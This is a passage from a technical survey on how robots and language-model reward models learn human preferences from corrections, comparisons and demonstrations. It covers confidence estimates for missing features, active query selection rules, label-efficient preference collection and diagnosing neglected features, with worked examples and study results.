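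The formula measures wasted effort in absolute terms. If the features change in proportion to the force, pushing twice as hard in the same direction divides $\hat\beta$ by four, so a firm correction seems less well explained by the robot's features than a gentle one. An efficient push can also mislead the robot. If the person lifts the mug straight up to clear a candle that the robot has no feature for, $\hat\beta$ is high, so the robot confidently learns to keep the mug high.

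To decide which values count as low, Bobu and colleagues collected pushes whose purpose they knew. The robot uses these data to turn $\hat\beta$ into a probability $q$ that its features can explain the push. It then scales down the update:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,p\,\Delta\Phi, \qquad p = \frac{q\,e^{w_{\text{new}}\cdot\Delta\Phi}}{q\,e^{w_{\text{new}}\cdot\Delta\Phi} + (1-q)\,g(\Delta\Phi)}.$$

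Here $g$ is a bell curve centred on no change, which treats the change in features as random noise. Since $w_{\text{new}}$ appears on both sides, the robot solves the equation numerically. If $p$ is 1, this is the original update. If $p$ is 0.1, the push away from the laptop raises the weight on height to 0.1 instead of 1. If the bell curve is much too narrow or much too wide, $p$ approaches 1 and the robot learns from every push again, so the designer has to choose the width carefully.

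### Does low confidence reveal a missing feature?

Bobu and colleagues tested the full calculation over many combinations of weights and $\beta$ on demonstrations, where the robot has time for it. Twelve people guided a robot arm holding a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The software had features for efficiency, distance to the table and distance to the laptop. It compared 19 sets of weights at nine values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 100, using 1,500 sampled trajectories to stand for everything the person might have done.

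When participants tried to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave high confidence in the correct weights. The other two came too close to the laptop, and the most likely $\beta$ for all 12 together was about 1, compared with 100 for a single good demonstration. When participants instead tried to keep the cup away from their bodies, a goal for which the software had no feature, the belief spread over all the weights at the lowest levels of $\beta$.

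The result changed when participants guided the robot around their bodies from a different starting position. Some of their routes also stayed well clear of the laptop, and one of these led the software to infer with high confidence that the person cared only about the laptop. Other participants took a short path that ignored the laptop, and the example from this group gave low confidence. With all twelve demonstrations combined, confidence stayed low, although the laptop explanation remained slightly more likely than the others. A feature the robot represents can therefore hide a missing feature that is correlated with it, unless some of the inputs break the correlation.

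For corrections, another twelve people each made single pushes to change the arm's distance from the table, its distance from their body or the angle of the cup. The robot did not learn during these movements. Afterwards, Bobu and colleagues varied which features the software had, so that the same push could count as explained or unexplained. The average $\hat\beta$ was significantly higher when the software had the feature the person meant to correct (p = 0.0017). Unexplained pushes still changed the known features noticeably, so a robot that learned from every push would have picked up preferences nobody had.

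Another experiment tested the scaled-down update while the arm was learning. Twelve people, ten of them with technical backgrounds, corrected a robot arm with seven joints that carried a cup too high or held it at the wrong angle. For each fault, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in another. Participants saw the faulty and desired routes beforehand. They used both the original update and the scaled-down one, without knowing how either worked. If the robot lacked the feature, they also had to correct any unwanted changes that their pushes caused.

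| | Robot has the feature | Robot lacks the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the features of the actual and ideal routes | No significant difference (p = 0.9991) | Smaller with the scaled-down update (p = 0.001) |
| Distance the weights travelled during learning | No significant difference (p = 0.16) | Shorter with the scaled-down update (p = 0.0025) |

Scaling down the update prevented harm when the relevant feature was missing and had no detectable downside when it was present, though a study of twelve people could miss a small one. Participants also reported less unintended learning. They did not report that the robot completed or understood the task better, which makes sense because a robot that ignores a push has still not learned what the person wanted.

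### How people choose their pushes

The formula for $\hat\beta$ relies on people choosing close to the easiest push for the change they want. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, had 60 people supervise an arm that placed coloured shapes into holes. Each person watched 64 attempts, and the robot was set to succeed in either 25 or 75 per cent of them. More effortful corrections were more precise, so people seem to trade effort against precision, but this is weaker than what the formula assumes.

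The study also found that people often didn't correct an incompetent robot when it needed help, and were more likely to make unnecessary corrections to a competent one. Wang and colleagues had expected the opposite. A robot's features may therefore be incomplete even if nobody pushes it.

The timing of a correction also carries information. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, turned 876 corrections from 120 people into comparisons. One kind ranks the corrected route above the rest of the planned one, and was particularly useful for inferring the person's goal. Another treats the robot's behaviour as getting worse as the intervention approached, and helped to predict when people would intervene. In the mug example, the timing would suggest that something goes wrong as the arm nears the laptop, but a reward built from height and tilt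 still cannot express the problem.

### When the robot can explain almost anything

Bobu and colleagues think the biggest limitation of their method arises with rich sets of features. The more rewards a robot can express, the more likely one of them is to fit any given input, so a missing feature looks like slight noise. In an extreme case of the formula for corrections, the robot has as many independent features as joints. A push on a seven-jointed arm consists of seven numbers, so if the robot required $u^*$ to match the changes in seven independent features, the only small push that did so would usually be the actual one. The wasted effort would then be zero and $\hat\beta$ would be infinite, whatever the person intended.

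In practice, Bobu and colleagues calculate $\hat\beta$ separately for each feature, which avoids this. However, a push meant to change two known features then looks wasteful for each. A longer feature list also makes it more likely that one feature happens to match a push meant to correct something else.

Detecting the missing feature then takes many inputs from varied situations, so that no single reward explains them all. Suppose the person pushes the arm up and away from the laptop, which a preference for carrying the mug high would explain. In another layout, a shelf blocks the way up, so the person pushes the arm down and away from the laptop. A preference for carrying the mug low would explain that push, but no fixed weight on height explains both. If every push happens in the same layout, a preference about height may explain even a long series of them. The update rules above treat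 each push as a separate piece of evidence. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) instead presents a method that learns from several corrections together, though to infer the person's objective rather than to find missing features.

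## Choosing which questions to ask

A person who corrects a robot decides when to push it, but with comparisons the robot chooses the two options, so it can look for pairs whose answers will be most informative. This is called active query selection. The information formula for a single weight shows how much this can help. Suppose again that the true weight is 1 and we want a standard error of 0.1.

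| Difference between the options | Person picks the better one | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 40,100 |
| 1 | 73% | 509 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 228 |
| 3 | 95% | 246 |

At three to five seconds per answer, the first row would take a person 33 to 56 hours and the third 11 to 19 minutes. An answer gives little information about the weights when the options are nearly tied, because the person chooses almost at random, or when the choice is obvious, because the person would answer the same way under many different weights.

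The best difference is 2.4 divided by the weight, so the robot needs a rough estimate of the weight before it can choose a good question. Most methods therefore choose one question at a time and update the estimate after every answer.

### Volume removal and information gain

These methods usually keep a belief, which is a set of candidate weight vectors with a probability for each. For a question about A and B, let $p_w$ be the probability that a person with weights $w$ picks A, and let $\bar p$ be its average over the belief. Sadigh and colleagues chose questions in 2017 by volume removal, which aims to rule out as many candidates as possible whichever answer comes back. With two options, the score of a question is

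$$1 - \bar p^{\,2} - (1-\bar p)^2.$$

The volume removal score is highest when $\bar p$, the average probability of choosing A across the candidate reward functions, is one half. This can happen either because half the candidates strongly favour A and the other half B, or because every candidate is indifferent. Bıyık and colleagues proved that asking someone to compare a trajectory with itself gets the highest possible score. They think volume removal works in practice only because the search for the highest-scoring question usually stops at a different one.

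They proposed information gain instead:

$$H(\bar p) - \mathbb{E}_w\big[H(p_w)\big],$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the answer in bits. The first term measures how unsure the robot is about the answer, and the second how unsure the person would be when giving it. A good question has a high first term and a low second one.

Suppose the arm has narrowed the weights on tilt and the laptop feature down to two equally likely candidates, (−1, −3) and (−3, −1).

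| Question | Chance of picking A under each candidate | Volume removal | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B are the same trip | 50%, 50% | 0.50 | 0 |
| A has 1.5 more tilt and 1.5 less of the laptop feature | 95%, 5% | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| A has 1 less of both | 98%, 98% | 0.04 | 0 |

Volume removal cannot tell the useless first question from the excellent second one.

Bıyık and colleagues compared information gain with volume removal in four simulated tasks, including driving and tossing objects into baskets, using 100 random sets of true weights. The robot learned faster with information gain in all four tasks. Simulated users also gave fewer wrong answers with information gain than with volume removal, but only slightly fewer than with random questions. In a study with people, 15 participants answered questions about two of the simulations and 12 answered questions about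 a real robot arm. Each participant answered 15 questions chosen by each rule, without knowing which rule had chosen them. Participants found the information-gain questions easier (p < 0.005), and in both simulations they preferred the behaviour learned from those questions.

The same approach gives a rule for when to stop asking questions. The designer assigns each question a penalty, for example for the time the person needs to answer it, and the robot stops when no question's value exceeds its penalty. Bıyık and colleagues prove that this rule is optimal, but their proof assumes that later questions are fixed in advance. A robot that chooses each question based on earlier answers may do better by continuing past this point, because the answer to a low-penalty question can show which high-penalty question is worth asking.

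### Asking only about what changes the behaviour

Precise weights are often unnecessary. In the first mug example, the detour around the laptop adds 1 unit of tilt and reduces the laptop feature by 3 units. With a weight of −1 on tilt, the detour is better for any laptop weight below about −0.33. Finding out whether the laptop weight is −1 or −5 would provide plenty of information but would not change the route.

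Wilde, Kulić and Smith proposed a rule in 2020 that ignores such differences. It looks for two plausible candidates, $w_A$ and $w_B$, whose best trajectories $\xi_A$ and $\xi_B$ would be costly to confuse, and asks the person to compare those trajectories. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the score is

$$P(w_A)\,P(w_B)\;(w_A - w_B)\cdot\big(\Phi(\xi_A) - \Phi(\xi_B)\big).$$

The dot product equals the regret from acting on $w_B$ when $w_A$ is true plus the regret from acting on $w_A$ when $w_B$ is true. It is zero if both candidates lead to the same trajectory. The drawback is that the robot has to plan the best trajectory for every candidate it considers.

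A more general rule comes from Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*. The designer supplies a function $f(w, w')$ that measures how well two rewards agree on whatever matters, such as the ranking of trajectories on the robot that will eventually do the job. The robot then asks the question $Q$ with the highest value of

$$\sum_{q} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{w,w'}\big[P(q \mid Q, w)\,P(q \mid Q, w')\,f(w,w')\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{w}\big[P(q \mid Q, w)\big]},$$

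where $q$ runs over the possible answers. This is the agreement the robot expects between two candidates drawn at random from its belief after the answer. Once all plausible candidates agree on what matters, further questions are pointless, even if the weights are still uncertain. Information gain is the special case in which $f$ is the logarithm of a candidate's updated probability.

Ellis and colleagues tested the rule on rewards learned in one setting and used in another. In one test, the robot asked questions about one model of arm to learn where to hold a spoon when feeding a patient, and the researchers evaluated the reward on a different model. In another, the system learned a standard of writing quality from a Reddit forum on veterinary questions and applied it to a philosophy forum. The new rule beat information gain in all the tests, by up to 85 per cent. Simulated users gave all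 the answers, about 95 per cent of which matched the true reward, so the tests don't show whether people find these questions easy.

### Changing the scene

If the laptop stands in a far corner, the robot can learn little about it from any pair of routes. CRED, a method from the University of Colorado Boulder, therefore chooses the environment along with the trajectories. It draws candidate weights from the belief, keeps a varied subset, and plans the best trajectory for each in a proposed environment. It then computes the information gain for every pair of these trajectories. An outer search proposes new environments, such as a table with the objects rearranged, and keeps the one that yields the most informative question.

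In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning*, Tung, Hayes and Roncone (2025) trained a first version of CRED on one grid map with four kinds of terrain and tested the learned rewards on three other maps. CRED reached the true reward within 15 questions, while the best alternative needed about 25. On the test maps, its routes fell short of the best possible reward by 0.7 per cent on average, compared with 4.4 per cent for the best alternative. Adding changes of environment to a method that plans only for the average candidate reduced the shortfall from 6.3 to 4.8 per cent on the grid maps, but increased it from 0.6 to 3.5 per cent in a second task, on street networks.

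*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) added a task close to the mug example, in which a robot carries coffee across a table that holds fruit, a laptop, a phone and other belongings. In simulation, the correlation between the learned and true rewards passed 0.95 within 10 questions. Twenty-five people who had been told to keep the coffee away from electronics then answered six questions per method. The median correlation was 0.97 with CRED and 0.75 with random trajectories on randomly arranged tables, but the difference was not statistically significant. In a simulated delivery task, random routes in random environments produced questions as good as CRED's. These routes did not have to reach the destination, which made them more varied but harder for people to judge.

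### Choosing the kind of feedback

A robot can also choose whether to ask for a comparison, a correction or something else. In Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, a robot learns which side effects to avoid, such as breaking a vase, and picks the format $f$ with the highest value of

$$\frac{\psi(f)}{V_f\, C(f)} + \sqrt{\frac{\log t}{n_f + \epsilon}}.$$

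Here $\psi(f)$ is the chance that the person will respond in format $f$, $C(f)$ is the effort the format takes, and $V_f$ is the gap between the robot's predictions and the person's feedback after the format's last use. $n_f$ is the number of times the format has been used over $t$ rounds, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant, so the square root favours formats the robot has rarely received.

In four simulated tasks, this method did as well as or better than always asking for the format that took the least effort or the one the person was most likely to provide. The best order of formats depended on the task. Demonstrations worked better before corrections when the robot had to push a box, but after them when it had to avoid vases. Anand and Saisubramanian assume that the feedback is always accurate and that the robot already knows how likely the person is to provide each format and how much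 effort it takes. They did not test the method with people.

### Saving labels for language models

Developers of language models collect comparisons by the tens of thousands, so even a modest saving is worth having. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, ask how many labels a learner needs to predict the preferred response in every pair of a given collection. The leading term in their bound is

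$$\rho^* = \min_{\lambda}\,\max_{z}\; \frac{z^\top H_\lambda^{-1} z}{(z\cdot w^*)^2},$$

multiplied by logarithmic factors. Each $z$ is the feature difference of one pair, $\lambda$ says what share of the questions goes to each pair, and $H_\lambda$ is the average information per question. The numerator is the variance of the estimated reward difference for a pair, scaled to one answer, and the denominator is the square of the true difference. A pair with a small true difference therefore needs a more precise estimate.

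Zhao and Jun also prove a lower bound for any method that works reliably on all problems of this kind. If no true reward difference exceeds 3, $\rho^*$ is at most about 2.8 times the corresponding term in the lower bound. If differences can reach 10, that limit rises to about 2,750 times. The guarantee is therefore tight only when no choice is overwhelmingly obvious.

Their practical rule asks about the pair with the largest value of

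$$\text{(width of the confidence interval)} - |\text{estimated reward difference}|,$$

where the width runs from the estimate to the edge of the interval. The learner stops asking about pairs whose preferred response is already clear. Suppose there are 100 features, each tested by its own pair, and all have a weight of 1 except one with a weight of 0.1. Leaving out constants and logarithms, a method that spreads its questions evenly needs about 10,000 labels, and this rule needs about 200.

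The rule tends to favour near-ties, where the two options have almost equal reward. The example at the top of this section needed 40,100 answers because its two options had almost the same features, but options can also differ a lot in their features and still be nearly equal in reward. Suppose one route has 3 more units of tilt than another and 3 fewer units of the laptop feature, and the person gives both features a weight of −1. The person is indifferent between the routes, yet about 45 answers are enough to estimate the difference between the two weights with a standard error of 0.1, because a small change in either weight would noticeably shift the choices. The formula doesn't account for the possibility that the person may find such questions tiresome.

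On Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, choosing questions with the rule led to more accurate predictions of held-out preferences than choosing them at random or with any of four established rules. Zhao and Jun trained only a linear reward on top of a fixed language model. In a synthetic test, always asking about the pair with the smallest estimated difference did much worse than random selection. Many of the close pairs tested the same combination of features, so this method kept testing that combination and collected little data on the others.

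In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested selection rules on a larger scale. For each of about 60,000 prompts, 30 language models wrote responses, a selection rule picked two of them, and another language model judged which was better. The researchers used the resulting data to fine-tune a model with DPO and to train a separate reward model. The table gives the improvement over the starting model, whose scores were 0.506 and 0.290 on a scale from 0 to 1.

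| How the pair was chosen | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain comparison (InfoMax) | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Two responses that both look good (DTS) | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| One that looks good and one that looks bad (DRTS) | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality (DeltaUCB) | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Always a large and a small Qwen model (DeltaQwen) | +0.137 | +0.100 |

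With DRTS or DeltaUCB, 5,000 to 10,000 labels gave better fine-tuned models than 60,000 labels on random pairs. The paper's headline figure, that one-sixth of the data can be enough, comes from this result. The reduction was much smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 labels to match the full dataset. Random pairs did well for reward models, and choosing the most uncertain comparisons beat them by slightly less than the 0.02 that Melikidze and colleagues treat as significant. Random pairs also did well with two other fine-tuning methods, provided there were many of them.

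The successful rules select pairs of responses with a wide gap in quality, although the one-weight calculation suggests avoiding such pairs. These responses probably differ in many features at once, and a judge is less likely to rank them in the wrong order. DPO also trains the model to imitate the chosen response, so it helps if that response is good. The rules reduce only the number of labels needed, since the pipeline still has to generate 30 responses to every prompt.

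Information gain is harder to compute for a neural network, because the robot needs a belief over thousands or billions of parameters. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) keep a belief over only 200 numbers, which describe the directions in which the parameters moved most during a short initial training run. A Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing estimate, updates the belief after each answer. In 12 simulated control tasks with 60 questions each, the method predicted preferences at least as well as four other ways of representing uncertainty, and it ran about five times faster than training five separate networks.

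Zhou and Biyik also tried three selection rules with all five methods. Choosing questions by information gain always did at least as well as choosing them at random. Choosing the question with the most disagreement between candidates, or the one with the least predictable answer, sometimes did worse. Zhou and Biyik used small networks and say it is unclear whether the approach will work for reward models the size of modern language models.

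### Pairs built from the best of several responses

Many developers choose pairs without any estimate of uncertainty. They generate $N$ responses to a prompt, find the best one, and pair it with a random other response or with the worst. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, worked out what reward such data teach. In the simplest version, where the rejected response is an independent draw and no single response is very likely, their result comes to

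$$r(y) = (N-1)\,\ln F(y) + \text{constant},$$

where $F(y)$ is the share of generated responses that are worse than $y$. The learned reward puts the responses in the right order, but the distances between them depend on $N$ and on what else the model tends to write. A response better than 90 per cent of the others beats a median one by 0.6 if $N = 2$ and by 4.1 if $N = 8$, however much better it really is. When the rejected response is a random one from the same batch, the result approaches this formula as $N$ grows. When it is the worst of the batch, the result approaches a different formula, which also puts the responses in the right order.

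A larger $N$ widens the margins but lowers connectivity, because it concentrates the comparisons on the best responses. Pukdee and colleagues recommend a large $N$ when labels are scarce, and a small one when labels are cheap and generating responses is the main expense. They also suggest generating more responses of intermediate quality between the responses that the reward model will later have to tell apart, since this widens the learned gap.

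All this assumes that the reward model can rank the responses correctly. If it cannot, the choice of $N$ also affects which responses it ranks wrongly. The learner minimises the same loss whether the best response is paired with a random one or with the worst, but over a different distribution of comparisons. When a feature is missing, the best-fitting reward depends on that distribution.

### What these rules do when a feature is missing

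An arm without a laptop feature could ask the person to choose between two routes with the same tilt and height, one over the laptop and one around it. The person would answer easily, and no question would show more clearly that a feature is missing. But the routes are identical to the robot, so every candidate predicts a 50 per cent chance of either answer. The information gain is therefore zero, and a robot that selects questions this way will ask almost any other question first. Volume removal gives the question its top score, for the same reason that it favours identical trips, but the answer is equally likely under every candidate and so leaves the robot's belief unchanged.

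The other rules have the same problem. Maximum regret compares candidates that all ignore the laptop. The rule of Ellis and colleagues favours agreement among such candidates, which can agree perfectly and all be wrong. Ellis and colleagues assume that some candidate predicts the person's answer to every question about as well as the true reward does, and that assumption fails here. Tung and colleagues also state in their 2025 paper that the robot knows the features. Rearranging the table could reveal the problem by chance, but CRED selects arrangements that are informative about the weights it already has.

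Active selection can also make the learned reward worse. Suppose the robot has a feature for how low a route is, which the person gives a weight of 1, but no feature for clearance from the laptop, which the person gives a weight of 2. In 80 per cent of the available pairs, one route is 1 unit lower and has 1 unit more clearance, and the person picks it 95 per cent of the time. In the other 20 per cent, one route is 2 units lower but has 1.5 units less clearance, and the person picks the lower route 27 per cent of the time.

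The robot sees only the height differences. A difference of 2 is more informative than a difference of 1 for any weight between about −1.7 and 1.7, so the robot keeps asking about the second kind of pair, where the difference is 2. Its estimate of the weight on lowness converges to −0.5, and it learns to carry the mug high. With random questions, the estimate would converge to 0.75, and the robot would learn to carry the mug low. On the full set of pairs, always taking the higher route loses 2.4 units of true reward per choice, while always taking the lower one loses 0.2. Choosing the questions also brings the standard error down to 0.1 after about 130 answers, instead of 570 with random questions. A stopping rule based on information would therefore end the questions early, with the wrong sign on the weight.

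This example is a deliberately hard case for active selection, because the informative pairs are the misleading ones. If clearance had been unrelated to the height difference, active selection would have done much less damage. The tests on language models are also somewhat reassuring. Real preferences surely don't fit a linear reward on a fixed language model exactly, yet Zhao and Jun's rule still beat random selection on held-out pairs from the same dataset.

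### Reweighting and random questions

Statisticians studied this problem well before reward models became common. Sugiyama addressed it for linear regression in 2006, and Bach for generalised linear models, the family that includes the linear Bradley-Terry model, in 2007. The standard remedy is to weight each answer by

$$\frac{\text{how often the pair occurs where the reward will be used}}{\text{how often the learner asked about it}}.$$

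Weighting the answers reduces the influence of pairs that the learner asked about too often, so the estimate converges to the same reward as with random questions. This works only if the learner has some chance of asking about every relevant pair, because weighting cannot replace missing answers. The learner can ensure this by choosing a fixed share of its questions at random. If a quarter are random, no answer gets a weight above 4.

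In the example with the missing laptop feature, the options compare as follows, assuming that the arm will later face the same mix of pairs:

| Choice of questions | Reweighted | Learned weight on lowness | Answers for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All random | no | 0.75 | 570 |
| All the most informative | no | −0.50 | 130 |
| A quarter random, the rest most informative | no | −0.34 | 120 |
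| A quarter random, the rest most informative | yes | 0.75 | 560 |
| Half of each kind of pair | yes | 0.75 | 360 |

Adding random questions without reweighting barely helps, because the misleading pairs still dominate. Reweighting corrects the estimate, but the mix with one quarter random questions then saves almost nothing, because rare answers get large weights and each adds a lot of noise. The split in the last row keeps more than a third of the saving and is close to the best possible here. To find that split, the learner has to account for how badly its model fits each kind of pair, whereas the usual information formula assumes the model is correct. Random questions can also help measure this misfit, since they provide a fair sample for checking predictions.

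Reweighting also requires the designer to know which pairs the arm will face later, and to recognise them by features the robot can measure. If someone moves the laptop, a route 1 unit lower may pass straight over it when it used to pass well clear. The robot still records the same height difference, so it has no basis for weighting the old answers differently.

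## Telling a missing feature from one that was badly taught or badly learned

A trained arm that carries a mug straight over a laptop may have no laptop feature, or it may have one that the demonstrations gave too little information about. It may also have learned the feature with the laptop in one place and fail to apply it after somebody moves the laptop. Or the person teaching it may have been unable to steer around the laptop, and the robot learned as if they had chosen not to. More demonstrations won't help if the feature is missing, and adding a second laptop feature won't help if the first is tied to the laptop's old position.

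A designer can narrow down the cause with these checks:

1. Find out what the person could have done. If the robot assumed the wrong options, correct them and learn the reward again.
2. Check whether any weights on the existing features explain the person's input, for instance with the confidence parameter $\beta$. If some do, look for features that varied widely between demonstrations and ask the person about them.
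3. If no weights explain the input and an object has moved, check whether an existing feature would explain it with the object back in its old place. If so, move the feature with the object.
4. If that fails too, treat the feature as missing and have the person teach it.

The methods below each cover only part of this sequence.

### What the person could have done

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed the cheaper, larger pack. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both packs concludes that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. The robot has the features it needs, but it is wrong about the choice set, meaning the options the shopper chose from.

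The same mistake can make a person look indifferent to the laptop. Suppose someone steering the arm with a joystick can only manage routes over the laptop, with laptop totals of 3 or 4, and demonstrates the route with a total of 3. The robot assigns equal probability to weights of −1 and 0 on the laptop feature and uses the Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$.

| Laptop totals the robot thinks were possible | Belief in the weight −1 after one demonstration | After five identical demonstrations |
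|---|---|---|
| 0, 3 and 4 | 12% | 0.005% |
| 3 and 4 (correct) | 59% | 87% |
| 3 only | 50% | 50% |

If the robot wrongly includes a route around the laptop among the person's options, each further demonstration makes it more certain that the laptop doesn't matter. If it includes too few routes, it learns nothing. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020) proved more generally, in *I Know What You Meant*, that when people always choose their best available option, overestimating their options can at worst make the robot completely confident in the wrong reward, while underestimating them can at worst leave its belief unchanged.

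They therefore compare each demonstration only with similar or simpler ones. The robot generates these by adding small errors, using fewer joystick commands or holding the commands steadier. Ten people taught a real arm three tasks with controls that kept them from showing what they wanted, such as a joystick that tilted the coffee whenever the arm moved sideways. The robot estimated the true reward more accurately and had lower regret than when it assumed people could demonstrate anything.

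Freedman and colleagues give the opposite advice, to err towards a large set of options. In their simulations on small grids, they measured regret against a robot that knew the correct set. If the person could give the best demonstration, assuming too many options lowered the regret by 0.04 on average. If the person could not, it raised the regret by 0.23 on average. The average reached 2.06 when the robot's set also left out some things the person could do, because the person's choice could then be the worst option in the robot's set, in which case the robot learned the opposite of the truth. The median was zero in every case, so a few bad runs produced these averages.

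The two recommendations suit different people. A large set does little harm if the person can show the best behaviour, but a small one is safer if their body or the controls prevent them from showing it.

A wrong choice set is easy to notice only when the person does something the robot treated as impossible. Otherwise a comparison can help, because the robot sets the options. It can replay the demonstrated route next to one around the laptop and ask which is better. If the person picks the route around the laptop, they weren't indifferent, though they may have been unable to demonstrate that route or not paying attention during the demonstration.

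### Features that vary too much

Merker and colleagues look for signs of inattention in how much the demonstrations vary. Someone who concentrates on keeping the mug level will tilt it by a similar total amount each time, but if they aren't thinking about the laptop, their routes will pass it at widely varying distances. The idea predates their work, and *Shades of Success* (2026) notes that methods for learning task constraints already use consistency across demonstrations to find the variables that matter and to track how their importance changes during a task.

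Here are five invented demonstrations. The last two rows give the variance simulated people might produce when they attend to a feature and when they ignore it.

| | Tilt | Height | Laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration 1 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Demonstration 2 | 0.2 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Demonstration 3 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Demonstration 4 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Demonstration 5 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Variance | 0.005 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
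| Typical variance if attended to | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Typical variance if ignored | 0.2 | 3 | 0.8 |

Height and the laptop feature both have a variance of 0.625. That is normal for height, which varies even when people pay attention to it, perhaps because some trips start from a higher shelf. For the laptop feature, it is over six times the variance an attentive person would produce.

To estimate the probability that a person neglected a feature, Merker and colleagues simulate people who attend to every possible combination of features. They repeatedly draw ten demonstrations from each simulated person and calculate the variances. For each feature, they fit one chi-squared reference distribution to the results from people who attended to it and another to the results from people who did not. The robot then finds the set of neglected features that best explains the variances it observed.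 With the numbers above, a chi-squared distribution with four degrees of freedom, and even prior odds, the probability of neglect is 0.6 per cent for tilt, 17 per cent for height and 99.9 per cent for the laptop.

The calculation treats the variances as independent, although features are often correlated. It also depends on the person having a real choice of routes. If the joystick forces every route over the laptop, the laptop totals hardly vary and the feature looks well taught. If the laptop stands in a far corner throughout, the totals barely vary whether or not people attend to it, so the variance can't show whether the feature was well taught.

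### Why the robot has to ask

A person who doesn't care about the laptop produces the same wide variation as one who cares but was busy keeping the mug upright. Merker and colleagues give each feature its own consistency parameter $\beta_i$, so the probability of a demonstration becomes

$$P(\xi) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\, w_i\, \Phi_i(\xi)\Big).$$

Indifference means $w_i = 0$ and inattention means $\beta_i = 0$. Either way, the term for that feature vanishes, so no number of demonstrations given in the same manner can distinguish the two.

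The robot first discards features that people are unlikely to care about. Merker and colleagues used a language model to judge, for each feature, whether ignoring it would commonly lead to a clearly bad outcome. This removes distance to the apple and distance to the fork, which vary widely because nobody cares about them, but it would also remove a real but unusual preference. The robot then says which feature it is uncertain about, such as distance to the laptop, and requests demonstrations that concentrate on it. When it fits the reward, it gives the laptop feature a low $\beta_i$ in the original demonstrations and a high one in the new ones, and does the reverse for the other features.

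A simulated person gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of four features, then up to five more on request. Using the variance test to choose which feature to ask about recovered the true reward faster than choosing at random. The gain was smaller for some pairs of neglected features. When the neglected feature was height, the reward was already high at the start because attending to the other three features happened to produce low routes. The method still worked after the researchers added four irrelevant objects. However, the simulated people either attended to a feature or ignored it completely, while a real person's attention can drift within a single trip.

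Twelve people then taught a real arm to carry a mug. In one condition the robot only asked for demonstrations, in another it first showed the route it would take, and in a third it named the feature it was unsure about. The researchers measured how much the true reward of the robot's top-ranked routes changed after the new demonstrations, as a share of the range between the best and worst test routes. It rose by 0.021 when the robot named the feature, but fell by 0.018 when the robot only asked for demonstrations and by 0.016 when it first showed its route.

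Most of this difference came from how the robot used the demonstrations. When the researchers weighted all features equally in fitting, the demonstrations from the third condition also lowered the reward, by 0.017. When they applied the special weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. But that weighting is justified only if what the person was concentrating on is known, and people who had only watched the robot's route often misidentified the problem.

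The request was also ambiguous. In response to uncertainty about the laptop, some participants showed a comfortable working distance and others stayed as far away as they could. Naming the feature didn't reduce the workload, and participants were as likely to prefer watching the robot's route as having the feature named.

### Comparisons about the neglected feature

Asking for more demonstrations puts the work back on somebody who has already struggled to show the feature. In their follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues have the robot ask for comparisons instead. The difficulty is that the belief it formed from the demonstrations may be confidently wrong about the neglected feature, and ordinary active learning spends its first questions undoing the error. They therefore edit this belief before the questions start. An invented example, with weights given as mean and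 standard deviation:

| Feature | Belief after the demonstrations | Belief before the first comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Tilt, well taught | −0.6 ± 0.1 | −0.6 ± 0.1 |
| Height, well taught | −0.3 ± 0.1 | −0.3 ± 0.1 |
| Laptop, under-taught | 0.0 ± 0.1 | flat |
| Apple, irrelevant | 0.2 ± 0.1 | 0.0 ± 0.1 |

The robot keeps what it learned about well-taught features, including how their weights are correlated. It discards what it learned about the laptop, whose weight is then limited only by the requirement that the whole weight vector be no longer than 1. The more often a language model labels the apple irrelevant in ten separate queries, the more strongly the robot pulls the apple's weight towards zero. Nearly all the uncertainty now concerns the laptop, so a rule that picks questions by information gain will select questions about it without further instructions. The robot can also tell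 the person to focus on the laptop, and then assumes the answers depend only on that feature.

Merker and colleagues simulated two scenes, the coffee table and a kitchen with a stove, and tested every choice of one or two neglected features out of four. On average, the edited belief gave a normalised reward 13.0 per cent higher than standard active learning after five questions, and 11.3 per cent higher after ten. The largest gain was 30.8 per cent, after four questions in the kitchen. Correcting only the irrelevant features helped less, so much of the benefit came from discarding misleading evidence about the neglected features.

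In a study, 12 people each answered ten questions per task, with and without the edited belief and with and without the instruction to focus. Both changes improved the rewards, and combining them helped more. The instruction also made the questions easier to answer and lowered the reported workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale. People reported far less physical effort than participants who gave demonstrations in the earlier study, but overall workload did not differ significantly.

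In this study, the robot had the correct diagnosis from the start, and a simulated person gave the flawed demonstrations. The earlier study also named the correct feature every time. So neither study tested whether the variance test can find what real people neglect.

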